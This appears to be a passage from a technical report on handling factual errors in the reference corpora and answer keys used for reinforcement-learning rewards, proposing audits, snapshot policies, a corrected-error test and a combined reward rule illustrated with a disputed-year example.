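Some errors are easier to fix in the corpus than to work around in the reward. In their review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi found only one remedy for wrong reference answers, which is to recheck them. For their database experiment, Zhu and Kang had one researcher propose a correction to each faulty example and a second check it independently. A third settled disagreements, which occurred only twice in 600 examples. The procedure is reliable but too slow for most developers to use on every question.

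Checking a random sample takes less work than checking every entry. If experts check 100 randomly chosen claims and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. But a sample mainly measures the error rate and finds few of the errors themselves. If 2% of 100,000 reference answers are wrong, checking 750 at random would find about 15 of the 2,000 errors. Developers can find more errors per hour by starting with entries that a contradiction search flags and entries where several strong models agree on a different answer. This selection misses errors that the models share with the corpus, so developers still need a random sample to estimate how many errors remain.

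Snapshots need a policy of their own, because an old one preserves corrected errors and a new one brings in AI-written text that Wikipedia's guideline forbids but editors haven't found. Two inexpensive measures would help:

- Before each training run, a program could compare the passages that decide rewards with the current articles, and set aside any question whose passage has changed. This catches known corrections and outdated facts. It misses errors that nobody has corrected.
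- A developer could take two snapshots a month apart and use only statements that appear in both. This would remove nearly all vandalism that editors undo within hours. It would also delay the use of genuine corrections by a month, and it would keep the old errors that make up most of the stock.

Developers also need a way to find errors in the corpus. When the policy repeatedly gives an answer that the verifier rejects during training, they could send the case to a reviewer who is allowed to consult sources outside the corpus. A similar check works for verifier errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers to mathematics problems, of which 38.5% were right. Using a small model to recheck rejected answers raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. That model still compared answers with the same key, so it could not have corrected an error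 in the key.

When a challenge succeeds, the developer has to find every reward that depended on the faulty entry. The developer can do this only if the program has recorded which passage each verdict was based on. The developer can then re-score the stored answers and train on the question again.

If the correction comes late, a policy that now rarely answers 1515 recovers slowly even with the right reward. If it has stopped giving that answer altogether, the developer would have to return to a model version saved before the damage, or train the model on ordinary text that states the date.

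### Testing with errors that editors later corrected

None of these measures reveals whether a trained model has learned errors from its corpus. Wikipedia's edit history makes a direct test possible, because it contains many statements that were wrong on one date and right on a later one. A developer could use them as follows:

1. Compare an old snapshot with the current articles and collect facts that have changed.
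2. Remove changes that only reflect new events, such as the election of a new mayor. Have people confirm from sources outside Wikipedia that the old statement was false and the new one is true.
3. Write a question about each fact, such as the year in which the Châtellerault dukedom began.
4. Record how often the untrained model gives the false answer and how often it gives the true one.
5. Train one copy of the model with rewards from the old snapshot, and a second copy with the same questions and settings but with the errors corrected.
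6. Ask both copies the questions again, several times each and in different words.

If the copy trained on the old snapshot gives more false answers than the copy trained without the faulty entries, those entries caused the difference. The second copy is needed because the model's original training text may already contain the errors or their corrections. Leaving half the errors out of the training questions would show whether the model also learns errors it was never rewarded for.

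The test needs a few hundred errors. If 20% of answers are false after training on the corrected entries and 30% after training on the old ones, that difference could easily be chance with 100 errors, but with 400 it would be more than three times the standard error.

Most of the work is the human checking in the second step, since each copy of a small model takes little compute to train. The test can only use errors that somebody noticed. Those are more likely to contradict other pages, so the result would probably understate the effect of errors that every source repeats.

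### A combined reward rule

The safeguards cover different failures, so a developer could combine several of them. The following rule is a proposal that nobody has tested. For each claim in an answer, the program would:

1. Collect what the snapshot and outside sources state about the fact, setting aside any source that fails the date test. A corpus that contradicts itself counts for neither side.
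2. Look for copying among the remaining sources and calculate the probability of each value.
3. If at least two independent sources agree on a value and its probability is 95% or more, treat that value as the reference. A matching claim earns +1 and a conflicting one −1, multiplied by a weight like *FARCA*'s.
4. Otherwise treat the fact as disputed. Every value found in the sources scores 0, and so does an accurate report of the disagreement. A value found in no source scores −1.

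The table applies the rule to four versions of the wrong-year case.

| What the sources state | Result |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia's box gives 1492, its text gives 1515, and a specialist history gives 1515 | Disputed, because only the history counts; neither year earns a reward |
| All of Wikipedia and three copies give 1492, and the history gives 1515 | Disputed, because 1515 has a probability of only 64% |
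| Editors have corrected the box, and the history agrees | 1515 earns a reward and 1492 a penalty |
| Wikipedia gives 1492, and so does an older book that made the same mistake independently | 1492 earns a reward, and the error survives every check |

Suppose the fact is disputed and the policy writes eight answers. Five give 1515, one gives 1492, one reports the disagreement, and one gives 1534, a year that no source mentions. The answer with the invented year has an advantage of −2.65, and each of the others has +0.38. The policy learns to avoid the invented year, and the reward does not favour 1492 over 1515.

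These safeguards reduce coverage. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer. If the contradiction search flags claims as often as CLAIRE did, it removes about 63 questions, most of them without a real contradiction. If 30% of the rest have no second independent source, 656 questions remain. If the rule catches 12 of the 20 wrong entries, the error rate falls from 2% to 1.2%, but the developer loses about a third of the training questions. The 30% and the 12 are guesses, and the true figures could be much better or worse. The weights also make the remaining questions count for less, since the average weight in Xie and colleagues' training was about 0.5.

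The third of questions lost to the rule would be concentrated in obscure subjects, where models also invent the most, because a minor dukedom may have only one reliable history while famous people have many independent biographies. The penalty for values that appear in no source preserves part of the training signal on these subjects. The model might still become more reluctant to answer, as one model did after training with Tong Chen and colleagues' binary reward.

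A developer can avoid running all the checks on every question. A question has no effect on training when all the policy's answers to it agree, so the program could compare the answers first and investigate the sources only where the answers differ.
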